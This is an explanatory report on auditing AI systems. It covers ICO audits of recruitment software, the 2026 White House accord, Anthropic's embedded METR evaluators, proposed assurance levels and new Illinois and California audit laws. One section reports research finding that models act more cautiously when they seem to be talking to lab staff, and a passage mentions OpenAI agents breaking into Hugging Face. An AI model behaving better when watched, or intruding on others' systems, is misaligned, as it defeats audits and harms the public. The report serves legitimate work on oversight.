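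The ICO then wrote to the employers that were probably making automated decisions and gave them a deadline to improve. By the time it published *Next steps*, 16 employers had confirmed that they would act on its recommendations. This is firmer than the advice given to start-ups at the accelerator, because the ICO can follow it with enforcement action.

### What a public auditor gains and lacks

An ICO audit is free and normally takes no more than a week of a company's time, so even Larkfield could manage one. The absence of a fee also removes a reason that a hired auditor might be lenient. The ICO's auditors could put the same questions to competitors who would not show one another their records. Cloisters' *Nine takeaways for employment lawyers from the ICO's recent audit outcomes report*, written by barristers, called the result an "unprecedented insight" into information that companies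 usually guard.

However, a regulator that relies on volunteers needs companies to keep agreeing to audits. The ICO normally publishes a summary of each audit, but it kept the names of the recruitment companies secret. When someone requested the 42 advisory notes under freedom of information law, the ICO (2024) released them with the identifying details removed. It argued that naming volunteers would make other companies less willing to take part or to speak openly. In June 2026 it was still withholding some information about the audits, according to its disclosure log entry *IC-520660-G9P6* (ICO, 2026).

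The argument has some force, since candour is the main benefit of a consensual audit. But an employer choosing software cannot identify and avoid the company that let recruiters filter people by guessed ethnicity, and candidates cannot find out whether that company holds their data. The ICO gave employers a list of questions to ask suppliers, which helps only if the suppliers answer honestly. It could also have published how many companies it audited, and how many had each fault, without identifying any of them.

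The ICO has since shown that it can name companies and keep their cooperation. In October 2026 it announced that ten large AI developers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, had changed how they handle personal data or promised to. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ICO chose 11 companies to supervise based on their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the British market and their use of higher-risk training data. The ICO paused its work with the eleventh, xAI, after opening a formal investigation into the company's chatbot. It named the other ten for improving, which is easier for a company to accept than being named for failing. Some of the changes were also modest. Anthropic rewrote a privacy policy to explain why it uses data from people who aren't its customers, and Apple said it would add detail to its documents, according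 to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*.

A harder problem is that the ICO audits few organisations. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO launches audit framework to aid organisations' compliance* counted 37 ICO audit reports in the year to that point, across every kind of organisation, and 16 of them concerned criminal justice. At that rate, the ICO will never audit most developers of hiring software. The audits are also brief, and the ICO warns that an inspection of three to five days "cannot be deemed to be conclusive".

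A regulator that employs its own auditors may still lack the right expertise. The ICO trains its staff in internal auditing, and some work towards a qualification in information security. The backgrounds it lists for them include policing, banking, IT services and financial audit, but not machine learning or statistics. In its award entry, the ICO admitted that the methodology for auditing AI was "still in its infancy".

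The ICO's choice of companies to audit may also suffer, because it depends partly on complaints. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that critics threatened the ICO with legal action for "ignoring" thousands of complaints. If the critics are right, the ICO could be missing some of the evidence that would lead it to the worst companies.

### Data protection law as a measure of ethics

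Unlike most ethics auditors, the regulator's auditors had criteria that the company had not written and could not refuse. Data protection law also covers a fair amount of what people mean by ethical conduct, since it requires companies to treat people fairly, tell them what is happening to their data, collect no more of it than necessary and accept responsibility for the result.

Data protection law leaves out many ethical questions, although the founders at the British accelerator treated compliance with it as the whole of ethics. Many employers begin with yes-or-no questions, such as whether an applicant has a certain qualification, and reject anyone who gives the wrong answer. The ICO does not count this as an automated decision, because the software applies a fixed rule and does not evaluate the person. An ethics auditor would want to know whether the job needs the qualification and whom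 the rule excludes. The law also does not settle whether an employer should choose apprentices by personality traits, even if the test is accurate and every candidate understands it.

Legal criteria can also change for reasons that have little to do with ethics. British law used to allow significant decisions by software alone only if the person explicitly consented, a contract made them necessary, or another law required or authorised them. Parliament relaxed this in 2025, and the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. The restriction now applies only to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, although companies must still provide safeguards. The European Union has kept its stricter rules, as Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* points out. The ICO plans a statutory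 code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which Linkomies's *ICO updates AI plans for 2026/27* describes as an attempt to give businesses legal certainty. Auditors will find the code easier to apply than a general principle of fairness. But an employer that rejects candidates by software alone could still pass an audit in London and fail one in Paris for the same treatment of candidates.

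## Outside auditors at the leading AI laboratories

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are larger and harder to audit than most makers of hiring software. In 2026 several of them promised to let outsiders check their work. These promises mainly concern safety and security, such as whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or might break into other computers itself. Such checks overlap with ethics audits when the auditor compares a company's conduct with its own published commitments. Fairness and consent, which occupied the auditors of hiring software, receive less attention.

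### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it asks companies to put four layers of control around their frontier models:

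- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

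The board committee would give internal auditors the direct access to directors that ethics staff at large technology companies lacked. The external auditor would report to the same committee, so a manager facing a launch deadline could not easily suppress a finding. But none of the four layers includes reporting to the public.

The accord also creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the text leaves room for later laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated it as a success in itself.

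Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from the minimum qualifications and quality reviews that Desai recommends.

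The objection is still a good one. A few employers in New York had another of their own departments do the audit, even though the law there did require independence. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and could supply the missing definitions, but the companies under audit would then be writing the rules for their auditors.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Amodei (2026) had made a more specific offer in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 17 days before the signing. Amodei argued that developers should slow the rate at which they make models more capable, so that safety work can keep up. Companies would need a way to verify one another's promises to slow down, so the plan's first step is for each frontier developer to take in "embedded evaluators", outsiders with lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its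 safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished models.

Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the evaluators would have the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without its editorial control. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had started to receive this access. It also named SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand how tests of frontier models can go wrong, and says they should not own shares in the company they evaluate. These criteria provide more of a definition than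 the accord does, but they apply only to Anthropic.

The METR team has six members. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms of their access. Anthropic gives the team laptops, office space and internal tools, and encourages staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto a publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

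These are better terms than most outside auditors get. ORCAA saw no code when it audited HireVue, and the auditors whom Schiff and colleagues interviewed usually wrote reports that the client kept private. The Northeastern team had a similar right to publish its audit of pymetrics, but it examined one product over a single summer.

Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison is generous, because a bank supervisor has the authority of the state and stays even when the bank objects. As SE Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Amodei implicitly concedes part of this, since the September essay asks governments to require the same arrangement of other frontier developers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also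 lists embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

### What METR was able to publish

METR published two documents about Anthropic in November 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines the company's assessment of the danger that AI systems will take over the research that produces more capable AI. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But unlike Anthropic, METR thought the models might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold by then.

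METR had therefore publicly disagreed with Anthropic, the company that gave it access, which none of the commercial auditors in the earlier cases is known to have done. But the disagreement was fairly mild, since both sides thought the risk was low. It does not show how the arrangement would work if METR concluded that Anthropic should withdraw a profitable model.

The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how confidentiality can limit what an outside auditor publishes. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could tell readers about the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were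 hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. This is broader than the narrow categories Anthropic described in October, although separate agreements may have covered the two pieces of work. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions therefore matter more than they would for a simple measurement such as a test score, because readers will often want to see ambiguous evidence before accepting an auditor's interpretation of it.

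Two critics had expected trouble over redaction. For *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks a company whose first proposal reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redaction would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Amodei had ruled out redacting a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but outsiders cannot easily tell when a company has a second motive for keeping something secret.

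Chiodo's verdict seems too strong, because METR's disagreement did reach the public. Some redaction is also hard to avoid, since a full account of a model's safeguards could help someone get around them. A better test of the arrangement is whether anyone outside Anthropic's management can read the whole report. Brundage and colleagues would give the public a summary or a redacted version, and give the full text to the board and, in some cases, a regulator.

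### A plan for auditing the whole company

That suggestion comes from the most detailed plan for audits of frontier developers, which Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched a non-profit called AVERI at the same time to promote outside audits and work on standards for them. AVERI does not carry out audits, but some of the paper's authors could benefit from the plan. Three worked at METR and two at the insurance start-up AIUC, which also gave money to AVERI.

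The plan covers developers whose systems are no more than a year behind the most advanced. It lists four kinds of risk:

- people misusing a model on purpose, for example in a cyberattack
- the model causing harm that nobody intended
- thieves stealing the model or users' data
- wider social effects, such as addiction to AI.

For each kind, the auditor checks the company's claims and compares its practice with its own policies, the applicable rules and the best practice in the industry. These are firmer criteria than a general promise to be ethical. But a company can set itself an undemanding policy, and if all the companies are inexperienced, even the best practice among them may not be very good.

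Auditors would examine the whole company because the danger may come from somewhere other than the released model. A developer might use a more capable model internally for months without selling it, and an audit of its products would miss that model. A well-behaved model can also do harm if a thief copies it and removes the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to cover computing hardware and how the company makes decisions, as well as software. Mökander and colleagues' three-layer proposal also combined an audit of the model with an audit of the company, but Brundage and colleagues' newer plan gives more attention to security and unreleased models.

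Outside audits are less certain to cover ordinary unfairness. Biased scoring of job applicants could count as unintended harm, but an auditor with limited time would probably look first at cyberattacks. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, an article from the American non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that badly designed outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's hiring law as a rule that was probably too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

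### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves. The auditor depends heavily on what the company provides at the lower levels, but takes less on trust and examines more of the company as the level rises.

| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What the audit covers | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
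| 1 | Limited access; much of the information comes from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best of current practice; proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| 2 | More unpublished information; less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Deeper access; fewer assumptions left unchecked | All relevant systems, procedures and risks | Not yet feasible |
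| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out serious deception by the company | All relevant systems, procedures and risks | Not yet feasible |

Audits at higher levels would also take longer, because the auditor has to check things that the company would otherwise just state. AstraZeneca's audit took 14 weeks and included no tests of its models, so a level 2 audit of a frontier developer would probably take several months. At level 4, a single visit would hardly be enough, because a company that wanted to deceive the auditor could wait until the visit was over.

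Larkfield, the imaginary company that scores CVs, could read such an audit. Suppose the developer of the language model it rents promises that no employee can read customers' data without a second person's approval. Larkfield sends the model thousands of CVs, so its own promise of privacy depends on the developer's.

After a level 1 audit, Larkfield could conclude that an outsider had tested the system, read the documents supplied and found nothing that contradicted the promise. It would still have to trust that the developer had handed over all the relevant documents and was following the same rule on systems the auditor never saw.

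After a level 4 audit, Larkfield could conclude that the developer was not hiding any important way around the rule, because the auditor would have searched for one without taking the developer's word on anything important. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) calls this level "treaty grade". Two rival governments that had agreed to limit their AI developers would need something like it, because each would expect the other to cheat if it could.

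The assurance level describes confidence in the auditor's conclusion, which can be unfavourable. An auditor could report with level 4 assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. A customer who sees only "level 4" in an advertisement might easily take it for a mark of quality, much as the public can mistake a certified management system for a safe product. The plan reduces this danger by asking auditors to state the scope, level, conclusions and their reasoning in a standard report structure.

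### Findings that expire

AI systems change too often for a yearly report to stay accurate, so Brundage and colleagues propose checking some parts of a company more often than others. Auditors would periodically examine in depth what changes slowly, such as governance and the staff's attitude to safety. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a further review. Software would continuously monitor whatever changes fastest, such as the settings of a live product.

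Each finding would also include the conditions under which it holds. For example, an auditor might conclude that a model refuses to help with certain attacks as long as a particular filter is running. If the developer replaced the filter, the finding would lapse automatically. This would have helped Larkfield when its supplier switched to a newer model, because Larkfield would have known from the lapsed finding that it needed to test the scoring again.

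Reviews after an incident need to be fast. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR published an independent investigation on 26 August. Outsiders had only weeks to get access, examine the evidence and write their account. Outsiders with deep access have also found gaps in a developer's own monitoring, which is a good reason to have auditors in place before an incident.

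Continuous checks would create their own security and staffing problems. A developer would have to build a permanent connection between its systems and the auditor's, which a thief might attack. The auditor would also need people to read the alerts. If the software raised 50 alerts a day and each took 20 minutes to examine, two people would spend their whole working day on them.

### Independence and secrets

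Auditors cannot do this work without seeing material that a developer has good reason to keep confidential. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Where even that is too risky, an AI system could read the material and summarize it for the auditors. This could work for routine records, but the auditors would need to trust the system, and if the developer had supplied it, they would again be relying on the developer's own account.

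The plan includes measures to reduce the conflicts of interest that arise from how private audit firms are paid. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties, and standard contracts would stop developers from choosing whichever auditor offered the easiest terms. People moving between audit work and the industry, in either direction, would face a waiting period. Brundage and colleagues also call for research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. One such method, tested in the Gujarat experiment, is to pay auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.

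Another proposal is an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. It could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. This would answer most of Desai's objection to the accord, because a developer could no longer decide who counts as a qualified assessor. But the body would have to recruit from the same small group of experts as the auditors.

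Auditors would choose their own measures instead of just confirming the company's, and companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Correction and influence can be hard to tell apart, because a developer that objects to the word "inadequate" may sincerely believe it is correcting an error.

### Auditors need to talk to people

Chiodo calls Amodei's view of what embedded evaluation requires "extremely naive". His first concern is the auditor's access. He told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none, and that auditors need access to people above all. He presumably exaggerates for effect, but one of AstraZeneca's auditors made a similar point about open-ended questions. In a large company, a document rarely shows which of several conflicting procedures the staff use.

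One argument for embedding evaluators is that they can ask an engineer at the next desk a question that would take a week to answer by letter. Сизов reports that Anthropic encourages such conversations. Embedded evaluators who attend ordinary meetings can also hear about problems that nobody had thought to mention and that an occasional visitor would not know to ask about.

Chiodo's second concern is that embedded auditors become friends with the people they audit. They get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Friday, and then find it hard to criticise the company. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", meaning that auditors gradually adopt the company's way of seeing things. A rule against owning shares does not prevent this, because it can happen even to auditors the company does not pay.

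SE Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. At the time, METR also worked from a shared research centre that hosted some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and concludes that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic.

The ties are a weakness, and METR deserves some credit for disclosing them. But they result partly from the field's small size, because people who understand frontier models have usually studied or worked with others who do. Barring everyone with a friend at a frontier developer would exclude many of the people best able to do the audit. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence that friendship has not silenced it, although outsiders cannot know what it might have written without those ties.

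Two precautions would reduce the risk, with moderate drawbacks. Evaluators could move to a different company every year or two, which would give them enough time to learn how a company works but less time to form loyalties. A second team based outside the company could also repeat a sample of the findings, like the engineers who rechecked the chimneys in Gujarat. Rotation would lose some of the knowledge that makes embedding useful, and rechecking would require still more experts. Neither precaution has been part of a published trial at a frontier developer, so their value there is uncertain.

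### Too few people for the work

Third, Chiodo thinks an audit team must match the development team role for role, because auditors cannot examine a job that none of them understands. If a developer has specialists in data collection, training, security and testing, the auditors need one of each. A team of only excellent testers could miss a serious fault in how the company chose its data.

Frontier developers can also outbid anyone who tries to hire qualified auditors. The work requires both technical and governance knowledge, and people with both often receive lucrative offers from the companies they would audit, according to Kahn. Even auditors who turn down an offer may avoid upsetting a developer they hope to work for later.

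Brundage told Kahn that "dream teams" could get around the shortage. Such a team might include people from an accounting or audit firm, security specialists who test computer systems by trying to break in, staff from an AI safety non-profit, and an academic. Desai similarly argues that technical evaluators know how models behave and assurance professionals know how to judge a company's controls and evidence, but neither group is automatically qualified to do the other's job.

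A mixed team is probably the best short-term answer, but it meets Chiodo's test only if it covers every important role. The hardest roles to fill are those that exist almost nowhere outside the frontier developers. An academic may understand the theory of training a language model but never have seen a training run that uses tens of thousands of chips. A team drawn from four organisations also needs someone to combine its findings, or each specialist may assume that another has checked what falls between their specialties.

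Money is a much smaller obstacle here than it was at Larkfield. In January 2026 AVERI was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff and all its other costs for two years, or about $464,000 per person per year. At that rate, a team of 30 auditors would cost about $14 million a year. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding in September, more than 2,000 times as much. Auditors with rarer skills would cost more than the staff of a research institute, but a frontier developer could pay several times the estimate with little effect on its finances.

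More money would not produce enough experts quickly, however, and independence rules would make them scarcer. Suppose 100 people in the world can audit how a frontier model is trained, and 70 of them have worked for a developer in the past two years. A two-year waiting period would leave only 30. If six developers each needed ten such auditors, the audit firms could staff only half the teams. The rule could instead bar people only from auditing their former employer, but a developer may be unwilling to show its secrets to someone who recently worked for a competitor.

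More access does not make up for missing expertise. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests would also help with the shortage of experts, because less experienced auditors can rerun well-designed tests, leaving specialists free to interpret surprising results. They are less useful for finding dangers that nobody has designed a test for.

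### Models that respond to who is asking

Auditors of frontier models face a difficulty that auditors of factories and accounts do not. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, reported that models behave differently depending on whom they seem to be talking to. The researchers gave models the same tasks but varied the user's apparent identity. According to Krywko, the differences were small on average, but when the user seemed to work at an AI laboratory, models gave more cautious answers and reasoned longer and more critically.

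A small difference can still mislead an auditor who is looking for rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1 of every 1,000 conversations with ordinary users, but in only 1 of every 2,000 when it appears to be talking to a laboratory employee. An auditor runs 1,000 tests. If *p* is the chance of a failure in each test, the chance of seeing none at all is

(1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>.

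This comes to about 37% if the model treats the auditor as an ordinary user and 61% if it treats the auditor as an employee. The auditor becomes much more likely to report a clean result, although the model is just as dangerous to the public as before.

Embedding might make this worse. The model may treat evaluators who use a developer's laptops and internal tools as employees, the users with whom Transluce found it most cautious. Transluce did not test embedded evaluators, but auditors could check for this effect by repeating their tests through an ordinary customer's account.

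Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this is no longer visible in newer models, so auditors cannot rely on the reasoning to detect it. He said the field does not really know how to solve the problem.

Chiodo would sample a model's behaviour when it has no sign that anyone is watching. Real conversations with customers are the obvious source, though auditors would need to protect the customers' privacy. Steinhardt doubts the value of having people evaluate random conversations, because this cannot reveal a new problem before it happens. Both are probably right, because samples of real use can show how often a known failure occurs, but only deliberate tests can look for one that has not yet reached a customer. Auditors could also compare the two, and count it as a finding if a model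 behaves much better in the tests than in real use.

### Reasons for a developer to agree

Frontier developers can afford audits, but an unfavourable one could delay an expensive model while competitors release theirs. Companies also do not always act on problems they know about. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from staff. Some months later, the company's models started breaking into other organisations' computers. An external auditor might have reached the same conclusion as the staff, but an auditor with the right to publish can make a warning harder to ignore.

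Brundage expects some of the pressure for audits to come from other businesses. Large customers could ask for an audit before they build a model into their work, and insurers could make one a condition of cover. Kahn reports that AVERI was already talking to insurers. Investors in a publicly traded developer might sue if it had neglected audits and a failure then cut the share price. Brundage and colleagues would also have the government require audits of the AI it buys, with stricter requirements for uses such as health and defence.

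These buyers and insurers have more influence than the investors who signed the start-up pledge, because a frontier developer needs very large customers and very large sums of capital. But the audits they push for would cover the risks they might have to pay for. A bank that uses a model to write software has a reason to care about security flaws in the code, and much less reason to care whether the same model encourages a lonely teenager to depend on it. Brundage and colleagues include that second kind of harm in their plan, but commercial pressure is least likely to lead to audits of it.

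Desai warns that an assurance process too expensive for smaller developers would leave gaps in the market. The same article describes a new joint service from the American accountants' institute and AIUC as a welcome step towards more rigorous assessments. The service combines a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of a company's AI agents. Even if Larkfield could afford it, its auditor still could not examine its supplier's model. Larkfield would have to rely on whatever the supplier's own auditors were able to publish.

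At present, a frontier developer can decline an audit, narrow its scope or end it. Anthropic invited its embedded evaluators, and it could withdraw the invitation under a new chief executive or after a bad year. The legislation Amodei has called for would take this decision away from the companies, and Illinois has already passed a law requiring audits.

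## Compulsory audits and registered auditors in Illinois, California and Virginia

Illinois is the first American state to require frontier developers to hire an outside auditor. The bill, SB 315, passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Skadden's briefing *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California and Virginia took smaller steps the same year, mostly on who may act as an auditor.

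| Law | Whom it binds | What it requires | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The largest frontier developers | A yearly third-party audit | Signed July 2026; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | A state agency | Criteria for recognising independent verification organisations | Approved 9 September 2026; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors who check compliance with state law | Registration and rules on independence | Became law 9 September 2026; registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
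| Virginia HB 797 | A commission of the legislature | A feasibility study | Approved 8 April 2026; report due 1 November 2026 |

### Which developers Illinois covers

Illinois's SB 315, now called the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies its audit requirement to a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. It would take 10,000 chips, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, about 116 days to reach the computing threshold.

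The revenue test exempts small companies, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A developer with $400 million in sales and several billion from investors could train a model as capable as its largest competitor's without having to be audited. It would still have to publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. Larkfield would have none of these duties because it rents its model.

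The Act addresses catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. This definition would not cover unfair rejections of job applicants, even if a model made a million of them.

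### A check against the company's own rules

From January 2028 each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework covers ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. The auditor then reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with these duties, lists any material deviations, recommends improvements and assesses the company's internal controls.

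The company writes the framework itself, and the Act sets no minimum for how safe a model must be. The audit therefore tests only whether the company keeps its promises, not whether those promises are strict enough. Suppose two developers each find that their model can guide an amateur through a dangerous laboratory procedure in 10% of attempts. One company's framework forbids release above 5%, and the other's forbids it above 20%. If both release their models, the auditor must report a deviation at the first company but not at the second, although the models are equally dangerous.

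The penalties may make this worse, because a company that breaks its own framework can be fined. A developer that promises four weeks of outside testing for every model is in breach if it stops after three, so a cautious lawyer would recommend promising "appropriate external testing" instead. That wording carries much less risk of a fine, but an auditor could hardly use it to judge whether the developer had complied.

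The Act does limit how far a company can go in this direction. Every framework is public, so customers and researchers can compare them, and a company that makes a material change must publish its reasons within 30 days. The framework must also describe how the company incorporates national and international standards, though it could describe very little. Checking whether a company follows its own framework is still worthwhile, because outsiders can seldom tell when it doesn't.

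### Access and publication

The company must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. None of the commercial auditors in the earlier cases had this legal right. But the right covers materials, and the Act doesn't mention interviews with staff or tests on the model. An auditor who has to judge whether senior safety staff have real power would want to talk to them, and could presumably argue that the audit is impossible without interviews.

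The company may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions are sensible for details of a model's safeguards, but if the company applied them to everything, the auditor would have little evidence to support a finding if it were disputed a year later.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may remove only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

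The state may not see much more of the audit report than the public does, because the company can give the agency or the attorney general a redacted version when they ask for it. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom of information requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some. Brundage and colleagues wanted the full text to reach the company's board and sometimes a regulator. Illinois would have done better to guarantee that a regulator receives it.

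The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit. It requires companies to hire an auditor each year from January 2028. The frameworks become compulsory on the same day, so auditors will have little conduct to examine at first. The public may not see the first reports until late 2028 or later.

### How Illinois defines independence

The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people who understand frontier model safety. The report must name everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs it.

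These rules would stop a company from hiring a firm it partly owns, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The Act does not require companies to change auditors, and nobody repeats a sample of the auditor's work, as engineers did in Gujarat. The Act also does not specify how much assurance the audit must provide. A developer could hire a firm that accepted most of the developer's statements without checking them, and the firm could defend this as long as it met "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist for frontier models.

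### Penalties and enforcement

A company that skips the audit, fails to publish a required document or doesn't follow its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. These sums are small for the companies involved. A company earning $10 million a day from a model would cover the maximum first penalty in less than two and a half hours.

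A public finding that a company broke its commitments may harm it more than the fine, especially if large customers or insurers read the report. The attorney general could also use the auditor's list of deviations as evidence, which makes a case easier to bring. Missing audits should be easy to notice, because from January 2027 large developers must file a disclosure statement with the emergency agency. The agency publishes a list of those that have filed and can check which of them have not sent an audit report. New York City never had such a list for its hiring law, which is one reason its enforcement was weak.

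Employees are another source of evidence. The Act forbids contracts that stop staff who handle safety incidents from telling the authorities about violations, and it forbids retaliation against those who do. Breaking the framework is a violation, so these employees can report a broken promise even if no other law required it. These protections would have helped some of the ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed, but only those worried about catastrophes.

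### Verifying California's SB 53

California has regulated frontier developers since 2025 without requiring audits. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have made third-party audits compulsory, as Lawfare recounts, and then convened a group of experts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, which became the basis of a new law, SB 53. Large developers must publish a framework much like the one Illinois requires. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, they must also summarise their risk assessments before releasing a model, and report safety incidents.

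*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November, examines how to make verification work. It explains SB 53 as an answer to a dilemma, since regulating AI too early may entrench rules that don't work and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check and future legislators can use.

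The report argues that the result depends on California's initial choices about which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports. The level of detail probably matters most for verification. An official can ask for the approvals if a framework requires a named team to approve every release, but has nothing to ask for if it states only that the company "takes safety seriously at every stage". Reading incident reports alongside the framework can then show whether a safeguard that looked good in writing worked in practice.

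Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step and say that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning the people, organisations and methods that could do the checking. A year earlier, ARI, an advocacy group for AI regulation, was harsher in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). It argued that without a robust requirement for third-party verification, the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. This seems right for anything that happens inside a company, because officials can check online whether a framework is missing but not whether the company ran a safety test badly.

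The Carnegie report's contributors illustrate how scarce such people are. Since finishing their work on it, one writer has joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined California's emergency services office. The report discloses all three moves.

### California's verification organisations

SB 813 is meant to increase the supply of auditors. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can become an independent verification organisation, an outside body that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. The agency must write criteria for expertise and independence, and procedures for suspending an organisation that misrepresents its work or has a serious conflict of interest. It must also convene working groups on standards, whose members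 must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

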